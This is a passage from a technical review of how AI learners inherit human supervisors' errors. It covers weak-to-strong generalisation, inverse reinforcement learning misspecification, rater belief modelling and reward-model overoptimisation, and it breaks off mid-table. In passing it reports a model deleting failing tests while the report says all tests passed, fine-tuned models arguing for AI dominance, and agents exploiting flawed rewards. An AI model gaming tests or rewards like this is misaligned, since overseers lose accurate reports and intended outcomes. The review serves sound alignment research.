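student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels.

Suppose a student learns to estimate house prices from a supervisor's estimates, using only floor area, and floor area fully determines the price. One supervisor has a mean squared error of 10, of which 9 comes from a dislike of red doors and 1 from overvaluing large houses. Another has an error of 4, all from overvaluing large houses. If door colour is unrelated to floor area, the student can't learn the dislike of red doors, so it ends up with an error of 1 when it learns from the less accurate supervisor and 4 when it learns from the more accurate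 one.

The student's limited view helps here only because door colour doesn't affect the price. If red doors did lower the price, the student would miss that too, and A would no longer be zero. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and a student worse than themselves, with an error of 6, in another.

Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can always identify the better teacher. They construct two situations in which the supervisors and students make exactly the same predictions, but the better teacher in one is the worse teacher in the other. Adding some correct labels can reveal which teacher is better, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are rather than on how complex the student is. These results cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and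 all the experiments are synthetic. Li and Cai leave open how often the more accurate supervisor is not the better teacher in practice.

The amount of training also affects whether a student copies its teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a teacher that can recognise only easy features, such as a dog's face, and a student that can also learn harder ones, such as its tail. The teacher correctly labels pictures that show both because it recognises the face, so the student can learn about tails from them. The student can then recognise a dog from its tail alone, where the teacher could only guess. With plenty of data, this happens early in training. If training continues until the student fits every label, including the wrong ones, its error rises back to about the teacher's level.

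*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its teacher even when the two are identical linear models trained in the same way. If the student sees as many of the teacher's labels as it has parameters, it reproduces the teacher exactly. With too few labels, it may learn too little. In between, it can pick up more of the teacher's knowledge than of its noise, and so outperform the teacher. The paper also cites a large study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

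The possible gains are large in theory. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple networks in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so that when the teacher's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to about a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can fall faster with more data than its teacher's does, but not if the teacher's training was already optimally tuned. Some of the improvement therefore comes from correcting flaws in the teacher's training, and human supervisors may not have flaws of that kind.

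In each of these accounts, the student does better because a limited view, a limited number of labels or a short training run stops it from copying perfectly. A more capable imitator with more data has fewer such limits, so it could copy more errors unless its designers add something that favours the truth over the label.

### Copying someone who knows more, or less

An imitator can go wrong even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In a 2021 post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, the AI researcher Leo Gao argues that a cloned model copies the demonstrator's confidence, which the model's own information may not justify.

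Suppose a customer service agent can see on a screen which of three depots holds a parcel, and tells the customer. A model trained on these conversations doesn't have the screen. If the depots hold 50%, 30% and 20% of parcels, the model names them in those proportions, with the same certainty as the agent. It is right

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

of the time. Lowering the temperature makes it name the largest depot every time, which raises this to 50%, but it still sounds certain. The best reply would be that it doesn't know, but the agent never had to say that, so the demonstrations don't contain it.

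More conversations wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the agent's words as well as anyone could without seeing the screen. Designers could try to give the model everything the person knew, but Gao points out that this is impractical and that they would get no warning if they forgot something.

The opposite happens when the model has more knowledge than the agent it imitates. A model that could diagnose a fault from the customer's first sentence will still ask the agent's five questions and then ignore any conclusion the agent wouldn't have reached. Gao considers this less dangerous, although it wastes effort and can lead people to underestimate the model.

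The same problem can arise when the demonstrator and the model have the same information but differ in skill. In Gao's example, they can use a calculator, but each use carries a small penalty. A model that is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, and a model that is better will use it too often.

Reinforcement learning can correct this, because a model that is too confident or too cautious gets less reward. But the reward may have flaws that the model learns to exploit. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve this problem, because it penalizes a useful change in confidence as much as any other change of the same size. Gao suggests looking for a penalty that is small for corrections to confidence and large for other changes.

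*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on how well calibrated a stronger student can be, and these limits depend partly on the supervisor's own calibration. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The paper also warns against training too long on the weaker supervisor's labels.

### From wrong answers to bad conduct

Copied errors may also affect a model's behavior outside the task it was trained on. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could lead it to give harmful advice and argue for AI dominance in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) asked in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* how much of the data has to be wrong before this happens.

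In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each from one of four fields: code, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the examples in a set were correct, and the rest were either obviously or subtly wrong. Another AI model then judged how well the fine-tuned models performed in that field and how they behaved on unrelated questions.

In finance, health and law, skill rose sharply as the share of correct examples went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. Conduct suffered noticeably only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. In code, wrong examples lowered skill but had no visible effect on conduct. Subtle errors harmed conduct more than obvious ones did in finance and law, but not in health.

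The paper contradicts itself about the effect of smaller amounts of bad data. The abstract says that 10–25% incorrect data badly damages skill but not conduct, the results section calls the effect on both insignificant, and the discussion says that dangerous answers became ten times as common. The results section best matches the paper's description of its graphs, but the disagreement makes any exact threshold doubtful.

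The study also has no model fine-tuned only on correct examples. The point marked as 100% correct is the original GPT-4o, so some of the damage could come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from the wrong answers.

The results suggest that a demonstrator's occasional errors are more likely to make a model worse at the task than to change its general behavior. But the wrong examples were deliberately bad, and a model trained mostly on bad advice might learn that it is supposed to give bad advice. The study didn't test sincere mistakes, which could have a different effect.

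### Testing real human errors

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated experts, small models or deliberately bad data. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers still needed to study the structure of human errors. Chess is an easy place to start. For each position that appears often in the Lichess games, a researcher could use a chess engine to check whether the most common move among weak players is a good one. The share of positions where it is a blunder would show how often a vote among these players fails.

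A fuller experiment would test what a model learns from such errors:

1. Ask about 100 people each of several thousand questions with known answers, including subjects where misconceptions are common.
2. Make a scattered copy of the data, in which a randomly chosen wrong answer replaces each wrong answer that a person gave.
3. Make a shared copy, in which the most common wrong answer to each question replaces all the other wrong answers to it.
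4. Train identical models on the original data and on each copy, then test them at temperature 1 and near 0, both on the same questions and on new ones of the same kind.

Each question has the same proportion of right answers in all three datasets, so the datasets differ only in the pattern of errors. If human errors are mostly random, the model trained on the original data should score about as well as the one trained on the scattered copy, and a low temperature should improve its score. If people mostly share their errors, it should score about as badly as the model trained on the shared copy. Suppose the scores near temperature 0 are 85% for the scattered copy, 55% for the shared copy and 64% for the original. The real errors then lower the score by 21 points relative to the scattered copy, which is 70% of the 30-point drop when everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same answer.

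A fourth dataset could test whether human errors are especially easy for language models to copy. It would replace each common misconception with an invented wrong answer that appears just as often. If the model learns the real misconceptions faster than the invented ones, pretraining has probably made it better at imitating human error, as Burns and colleagues feared.

The experiment needs questions with known answers, but a learner that surpasses people will also work on questions whose answers nobody can check. People may be more likely to make the same mistakes on those questions, because nobody has been able to correct them.

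## How accurate a model of human error has to be

Shared mistakes do less harm to a learner that infers goals if it expects them, because it can correct for them before deciding what the person wants. Behaviour alone can't show how large the correction should be, so the learner's model of human error has to come partly from other sources, and it will always be somewhat wrong. How accurate the model has to be depends on what the learner has to decide.

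In the two-option example, A is worth 1 more to the person than B, but the person's habit leads a Boltzmann learner to put B ahead by 1.39. The habit therefore adds 1 + 1.39 = 2.39 to B's appeal. If the learner assumes that habit adds some pull h towards B, then

inferred lead of A = h − 1.39

| Assumed pull of the habit | Inferred lead of A | What the optimiser picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | B |
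| 1 | −0.39 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | A |
| 2.39 (correct) | 1 | A |
| 4 | 2.61 | A |

Any assumed pull above 1.39 leads to the right choice. The learner can underestimate the habit's pull by 40%, or overestimate it tenfold, and still pick A every day. But a correction that is too small has no effect, since a learner that assumes a pull of 1 picks B just as often as one that assumes none.

The learner needs a more accurate estimate of the pull when A costs more than B. If A costs an extra 0.5, it is still the better choice, but a learner that assumes a pull of 1.5 estimates A's advantage before cost at only 0.11 and picks B. If A costs an extra 2, B is better, but a learner that assumes a pull of 4 still picks A. The assumed pull must be between 1.89 and 3.39 to get both decisions right. If the person has no habit and simply likes B, any correction above 1.39 makes the learner wrongly pick A when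 the prices are equal.

### What noisy rationality tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which errors a learner can ignore. It considers a learner that assumes noisy rationality and has unlimited data on a person who takes every possible action at least occasionally. This learner is guaranteed to find the truly best policies if and only if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any worse one. The person who picks A 6 times in 10 because of lapses meets this condition, but the person with the habit doesn't.

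A learner that assumes noisy rationality can find the best policy even if the human's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour can't tolerate any departure from it. But if the learner also has to rank the policies below the best one correctly, the behaviour must fit the Boltzmann formula exactly, and the learner can be wrong only about the rationality coefficient.

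These guarantees also require the learner to know how steeply the person discounts the future and how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that slightly wrong assumptions about these can lead to very wrong conclusions, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learned reward can be essentially unrelated to the true one.

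Suppose a reward function gives 99 points for entering a hallway and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty counts for 0.99 × 100 = 99 points on entry, so the two cancel out and the hallway doesn't affect behaviour. A learner that assumes 0.99 therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the person's reward function includes this bonus and penalty. If the real factor is 0.98, the penalty counts for only 98 points on entry, and each trip through the hallway is worth one point. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, each trip would be worth 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

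This is a worst case, and nothing would lead a learner that prefers simple rewards to infer such a hallway. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions the learner considers could remove the problem, as long as the true one is still included. But studies of how people discount the future give a fairly wide range of estimates, so designers can't expect to get the discount factor exactly right.

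They also prove that a tiny change in observed behaviour can completely reverse the learned ranking of policies. Such a reversal may do little harm. If one person picks A 50.1% of the time and another picks it 49.9% of the time, a Boltzmann learner ranks the options in opposite orders for the two, but each person is so close to indifferent that a wrong choice would reduce their reward by only about 0.004.

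### When a better error model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, although it starts with a similar warning. For example, a person might want a dial that runs from 0 to 1 set near 0, but be a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to choose a setting within a thin sliver at the very top. If the sliver is thin enough, they will still rarely choose a setting there, so their overall behaviour will barely depart from the model. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the learner will conclude that they want the dial at 1.

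Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any set of recorded choices, provided the actions are continuous. They think the case is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk would have to occur at exactly the choices that were recorded.

Under a further condition, they prove that the error in the reward can't grow faster than the error in the model:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

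D is the average KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with the true reward. The constant c describes how strongly the probabilities of different choices depend on the reward. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes attractive again as that reward rises further.

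This holds in the two-option example. As the assumed pull rises from 0 to 1.5 to 2, D falls from 0.61 to 0.07 to 0.01, and the squared error in A's lead falls from 5.7 to 0.8 to 0.15.

Even simple tasks can break the condition. In one small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The guarantee can also be so weak that it rules out almost nothing. Their upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause is 167 nats when there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, the assumed factor is 0.98 and the true one is 0.97.

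Hong and colleagues' experiments went better than the formula suggests. With simulated biases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. They then collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into a near-optimal model.

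In each of these experiments the learner had to infer a single number, and the theory assumes that only one reward fits the data. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. They also object to judging rewards by numerical distance, because a reward that puts A ahead of B by 0.05 is close to one that puts B ahead by 0.05, yet the two recommend opposite choices. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the learner has to infer. A designer who knows that a pilot wants to land, and needs to infer only where the pad is, can probably use a rough error model. Trying to learn everything a person values is much closer to the case that Skalse and Abate analyse.

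### Mistakes as evidence

An error that the learner understands can reveal more about a goal than perfect behaviour does. Someone who always picks the better option would pick A every time, whether A was better by 0.1 or by 10. A noisily rational person would pick A 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the learner can estimate how strongly they prefer A from how often they fail to pick it.

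*Human irrationality* tested this in a driving simulator, with simulated drivers who had one of four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in the same way whatever their preferences, so an observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who swerved off the road to overtake. An observer who knew these drivers were short-sighted learned about as much as if someone had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

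In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested had some setting at which a learner with a correct model of the person's irrationality did better than it would have with a perfectly rational person. A learner that wrongly assumed the person was noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, if a short-sighted person goes for a small reward nearby because they can't see a large one further off, that learner concludes the large one isn't worth much to them.

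In tests with simulated people, a learner that knew the type of bias often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. A learner also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness than when it assumed none. However, a learner needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

### Where an error model can come from

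A designer can start with a list of named biases, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did in the study of the walker and the donut shop, but the learner then has to assume that the real bias is on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, allows two weeks for it, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. A learner whose list contains only impatience may conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

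Reddy, Dragan and Levine instead estimate a person's false beliefs about how the world responds. Suppose a Lunar Lander player thinks the side thrusters are stronger than they are and keeps landing short of the pad. A learner that assumes the player understands the thrusters will infer that the pad is where the player lands, while one that works out the false belief can infer that it is further along. This method assumes that the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs, so the learner may attribute errors caused by habit or impatience to a false belief about physics.

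Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data without naming them. Their neural network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do, so its internal settings come to represent how that person plans. They assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which may be false if people use different rules of thumb for different jobs. They also need one of two further assumptions:

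- If they know the person's goal in some tasks, they train the network on those, then hold it fixed and look for the rewards that explain behaviour in the other tasks.
- If they know no goals but assume the person is close to optimal, they first train the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people with several biases navigating grids. An optimal planner using the learned rewards collected 89.5% of the possible reward when some goals were known and 86.4% when none were. With the same network, assuming that people were optimal gave 67.0%, and assuming that they were noisily rational gave 79.7%. Without the step that starts the network near optimal behaviour, the result fell to 2.6%, so the method depended heavily on the assumption that people are close to optimal.

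They conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning program reached 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the network. The full results are more favorable to the method. Averaged over all the simulated people, including those who acted with random noise, the exact planner reached only 71.9%, less than either learned version. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each test used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than most people would give.

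### Choosing which way to be wrong

When designers can't avoid a mistake, they can sometimes choose the less harmful one. Take the person who tilts a coffee cup because the robot's controls are awkward. Suppose they can't spill less than 75%, and the robot is deciding between two goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and pouring it out. Each extra quarter of a cup raises or lowers the return by 1. With rationality 1 and equal starting odds, the robot's belief depends on which other outcomes it thinks the person could have produced:

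| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Belief in "keep the coffee" after one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 75 or 100% (correct) | 73% | 95% |
| Only 75% | 50% | 50% |

In the worst case, a robot that assumes a person has more options than they do becomes nearly certain of the wrong goal, while one that assumes fewer learns nothing and stays as uncertain as it was. *I Know What You Meant* proves this on the assumption that people always choose the best option they have. The result is weaker if people slip. If the robot's short list of options contains only the recorded attempt and a better one, it will interpret an accidental spill as a preference for spilling.

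Waiting for people to show the whole range of what they can do takes too long, because they are trying to do well. In one calculation, a fairly careful person with two possible outcomes has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one at least once in 50 attempts. The proposed method instead generates alternatives by adding small errors to the person's commands, leaving some commands out, or holding them steady for longer. In a study with ten students and three tasks, including the coffee cup task, it inferred the goals more accurately than a method that assumed people could show anything.

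A similar choice arises when the learner doesn't know whether someone is teaching it. A teacher picks examples for what they convey, so a learner can draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose a robot must work out whether someone wants only the mugs put away or both the mugs and the plates, and the two possibilities are equally likely. It watches them put away one item. Someone who wants only the mugs put away picks a mug. Someone who wants both put away picks a mug or a plate at random, unless they are teaching, in which case they pick a plate to show that they want both.

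If the person picks a mug, a robot that assumes teaching is certain that they want only the mugs done. A robot that doesn't assume teaching is only two-thirds sure. Say a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes and a question takes 2, so the unsure robot asks. The average cost in minutes is then:

| | Person is teaching | Person isn't teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes teaching | 0 | 5 |
| Robot doesn't assume it | 1 | 1.5 |

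Wrongly assuming that the person is teaching adds 3.5 minutes, while failing to notice a real teacher adds 1 minute. Failing to notice a teacher would be the worse mistake if a wrong guess were less than five times as bad as a question. For most serious tasks a wrong guess is far worse than that, so it is safer not to assume by default that the person is teaching.

### Correcting the people who rate language models

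People who compare a language model's answers rely on their beliefs about what the model did, and these can be wrong. For example, an evaluator who sees a report that all the tests passed may not realise that the model deleted the failing ones. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback through a model of what the evaluator believes the AI did. They characterise when this is enough to identify the evaluator's values. Because an exact belief model is unrealistic, they also define a looser requirement, called covering, and suggest using large AI models to build belief models that meet it.

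Raters may also misjudge what the model will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. A rater who expects a perfect driver prefers the cliff road, and a clumsy driver trained on that preference goes over the edge. For a simplified setting, the paper proves that the loss in return is at most δ / (1 − γ), where δ is how far the rater misjudges the value of an action and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 can reduce the return by up to 5.

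In one experiment, simulated raters trained an agent that sometimes moved at random in a grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were random, its average return was −7.4 if the rater knew this, −8.5 if the rater assumed no moves were random, and −10.9 if the rater assumed 10% were. Assuming 10% was closer to the truth than assuming none but led to a worse agent, so a more accurate error model doesn't always produce better behaviour.

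Real raters' beliefs affect their answers. Dandekar and colleagues showed people a video of a self-driving car either doing well or crashing, then asked them to compare pairs of other drives. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often, though the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The theory should also apply to language models, but these experiments didn't involve any.

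Horter and colleagues, whose simulated raters favoured biased answers by 3 to 1, tried to correct raters' biases directly. A separate language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced each judgment, and the reward model then uses a different rationality coefficient for each one:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. A low β makes a judgment count for less.

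The ten choices made by the person with the habit can be treated as eight votes for B and two for A. A comes out ahead if each vote for it has more than four times the β of a vote for B. With k = 6 and θ = 0.5, a judge that puts the chance of bias at 80% for the B votes and 20% for the A votes gives them β values of 0.14 and 0.86. The ratio is about 6, so the learned reward is higher for A, by about 0.7. The judge has to identify which votes are likely to be biased, but it doesn't have to estimate how strong the habit is.

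In the experiment, the correction raised the share of right answers from 1.8% to 67.6%, well above the 42.4% that the model scored before training. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones 5 to 1, the share still reached 53.5%. The gains depended on how well the judge recognised the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where it was close to guessing.

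The method also needed some correct answers to set k and θ, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge got things backwards. Such data can be collected for probability puzzles but not for matters of taste. If the person really likes B, a judge that treats every vote for B as suspect will overrule them. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

### Testing an error model

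Since predictive accuracy can't show whether an error model is good enough, a test needs people whose goals the researchers already know. Asking people what they want isn't sufficient, because, as *Human irrationality* points out, their answers may be biased too. Researchers could instead pay people according to a published score:

1. Have people perform many tasks for pay, including tasks that tend to trigger habits, false beliefs and short-sightedness.
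2. Fit the error model on half of the tasks, using the known scores.
3. On the other half, hide the scores from the learner, let it infer them from behaviour, and train an optimiser on the result.
4. Compare the optimiser's true score with the people's own, and with the score of a learner that makes no correction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with every error model that fits the first half about equally well.

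The error model is good enough for these tasks if the optimiser beats the people in every repetition. In the two-option example, if the data show that the habit's pull is between 1.8 and 3, every value in that range leads to A, so a more precise measurement would not change the choice. If the data only show that it is between 1 and 3, the learner should ask the person or collect more data before acting. The test should also include people the researchers pay more for B, because otherwise an error model that treats every choice of B as a mistake would pass.

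People may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals than when they earn points. Their biases may also vary with the kind of task, so a model of human error that passes tests on driving games could still fail on ratings of legal advice.

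## Whether a learned reward stays right beyond the demonstrations

Even with a good model of human error, a learner fits its reward function to behaviour that people have already produced. Once it outperforms everyone in the data, it relies most on the reward in new situations, whose value no demonstration shows. Brown and colleagues proved conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to surpass its demonstrator, but these depend on the reward's largest error in any state, which may well occur in a state no demonstrator reached.

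Optimisation adds to the problem, because a learner seeking the highest predicted reward will find states that the reward function overrates as well as states that are really good.

### Pong, Hero and Q*bert

Video games keep a true score, so researchers can check a learned reward against it. Brown and colleagues did this for T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. They compared predicted and true returns on playthroughs that included some far better than any demonstration. The predictions tracked the true returns well in five of the eight games but were less accurate in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

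In Pong, the first player to reach 21 points wins. T-REX came to prefer long games that neither side won clearly. Every demonstrator had lost, the best of them by 6 points, and a losing player who improves also makes the game last longer:

| Final score (player first) | Margin | Points played |
|---|---|---|
| 0–21 | −21 | 21 |
| 15–21 (best demonstration) | −6 | 36 |
| 19–21 | −2 | 40 |
| 21–19 | 2 | 40 |
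| 21–5 | 16 | 26 |

In the demonstrations, games with a better margin always had more points played, so a reward for long games explained the ranking as well as a reward for winning. The two rewards rank games differently only once the player starts to win easily. T-REX lost by 2 points on average, which is about the result a reward for long games would produce.

The agent's score of zero on Hero is harder to explain. In this game, the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. The lowest predicted reward sensibly went to a screen where the player's own bomb kills the player, but the screen with the highest was difficult to interpret. Brown and colleagues attributed the score to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity, but didn't test either explanation.

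In Q*bert the learned reward also tracked the true score poorly, yet the agent easily beat the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to earn points by getting an enemy called Coily to jump off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

The demonstrator here was a program trained to maximise the score, so a higher score was better by the standard it was trained on. A human demonstrator might have wanted to clear the levels, and might regard an endlessly repeated trick as a way of avoiding the game. Brown and colleagues could have shown the recording to human players and asked whether it was a better game than theirs, but they don't report doing so.

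The score is weak evidence that T-REX learned the right reward. The agent scored twice as high with the crowd workers' rankings, about a quarter of which were wrong, as with perfect ones, so the higher score was probably due to luck.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

The usual way to check a learned reward is to see whether it predicts comparisons that it wasn't trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how little this can reveal. They trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The true reward supplied every label, so there were no human errors, and the network received all the information it needed. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

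| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the problem was in the rewards rather than the policy training. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

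In the feeding task, most of the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. In these attempts, a spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth is better than one 20 cm in front. This fits a rule that closer to the mouth is better, but it fits equally well with a rule that further towards the back of the head is better. The two rules give different results only once the spoon has passed the mouth. The network learned something close to the second rule, and the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

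In the reaching task, good attempts had involved slightly faster movement, so the robot folded its arm and spun. In the test data, the reward function correctly rated a folded arm below a successful reach, but it had never rated one spinning at high speed.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in a feeding task, but only from 0% to 1% in a scratching task. Predicting comparisons more accurately didn't reliably improve behaviour either. In tests with noisy labels, a reward that predicted 99.5% of comparisons correctly led to worse behaviour than one that was trained on less data and predicted 98.5%.

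Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on the reaching task. With enough data, the learned reward was also roughly right for HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. Extrapolation seems safest when the goal is a single quantity that the learner can observe directly and that keeps rising as performance improves.

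These were small networks, but language models can make the same kind of mistake, learning one preference while being trained on another. A 2026 study found, for example, that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on ordinary pairs of answers.

### Overoptimisation

Optimising a learned reward can also help up to a point and do harm beyond it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that point lies. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the human and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

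One way to optimise is to write n replies and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. The further this moves the model from its starting point, the larger d becomes, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how much the learned reward helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

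| Replies to choose from | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing from 8,000 replies is no better than choosing from 10, and choosing from 24 million gives no benefit at all. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd.

The simplest kind of random error can't produce such a fall. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both had the same variance, half of any predicted gain would be real, so the true score would keep rising, though more slowly than the prediction. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had some other form or the reward was wrong in another way, as it would be if it depended on the wrong feature.

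Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall in true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more, since its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. This result is mildly reassuring about more capable learners, but it comes from only two sizes of GPT-3-era model.

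Methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model, also suffer from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the outputs. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't remove overoptimisation.

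Gao and colleagues couldn't say exactly how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

- σ is how much the true quality of replies varies.
- K is the limit on KL divergence from the starting model.
- M is the number of comparisons.
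- p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

With p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. The best K grows roughly as ln(pM), so the same increase in data justifies moving about 14 nats from the starting model instead of 7.

The proof treats replies as unrelated, so comparing two of them gives no information about a third, and rewards don't extrapolate at all. Real reward models do generalise, and Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on new prompts. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge, trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest true score each one reached. The square-root-of-log curve explained 95–99% of the variation in that peak. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly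 better for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy, so the fit doesn't establish that the theory's assumptions are right. This study and Gao and colleagues' study both used an AI judge in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Limits, ensembles and bounds

Given the formula, a simple safeguard would be to stop training before the true score peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the true score at any given distance. Tien and colleagues tried penalising their robot for leaving the training data, using a second network to detect when it had. Performance got even worse, because the robot could exploit errors in that network too.

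Another safeguard is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. In the T-REX robot experiments, the reward was the average of five networks. Averaging reduces the errors that networks make independently, but not those they share. Five networks trained only on examples with a spoon in front of a face could all assign higher rewards to positions further back. Even with T-REX's ensemble, the four-legged robot Ant fell far short of its best demonstration. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in a 2023 paper on language models that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

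Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, consider far more alternatives. Their method, Bayesian REX, puts a lower bound on how well a policy is likely to do:

1. A neural network learns to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers.
2. The program draws 200,000 reward functions, each a different weighting of those numbers, and favours weightings that fit the ranked demonstrations.
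3. It calculates the policy's return under every one of them.
4. It takes the 5th percentile as the lower bound, so 95% of the sampled reward functions give the policy a higher return.

Suppose 90 out of 100 reward functions give a policy a return of 20, and the other 10 give it −50. The average return is 13, but the bound is −50.

The lower bound made it possible to detect a useless policy in the shooting game Beam Rider. An agent that did nothing survived for almost 100,000 steps and scored zero. Its average predicted return was 102.5, while the highest among four partly trained players was 57.6. But its lower bound was −1,557, while the highest among the four players was 31.5.

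In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break rows of bricks, the result was less encouraging:

| Policy | True score | Average prediction | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more rankings |
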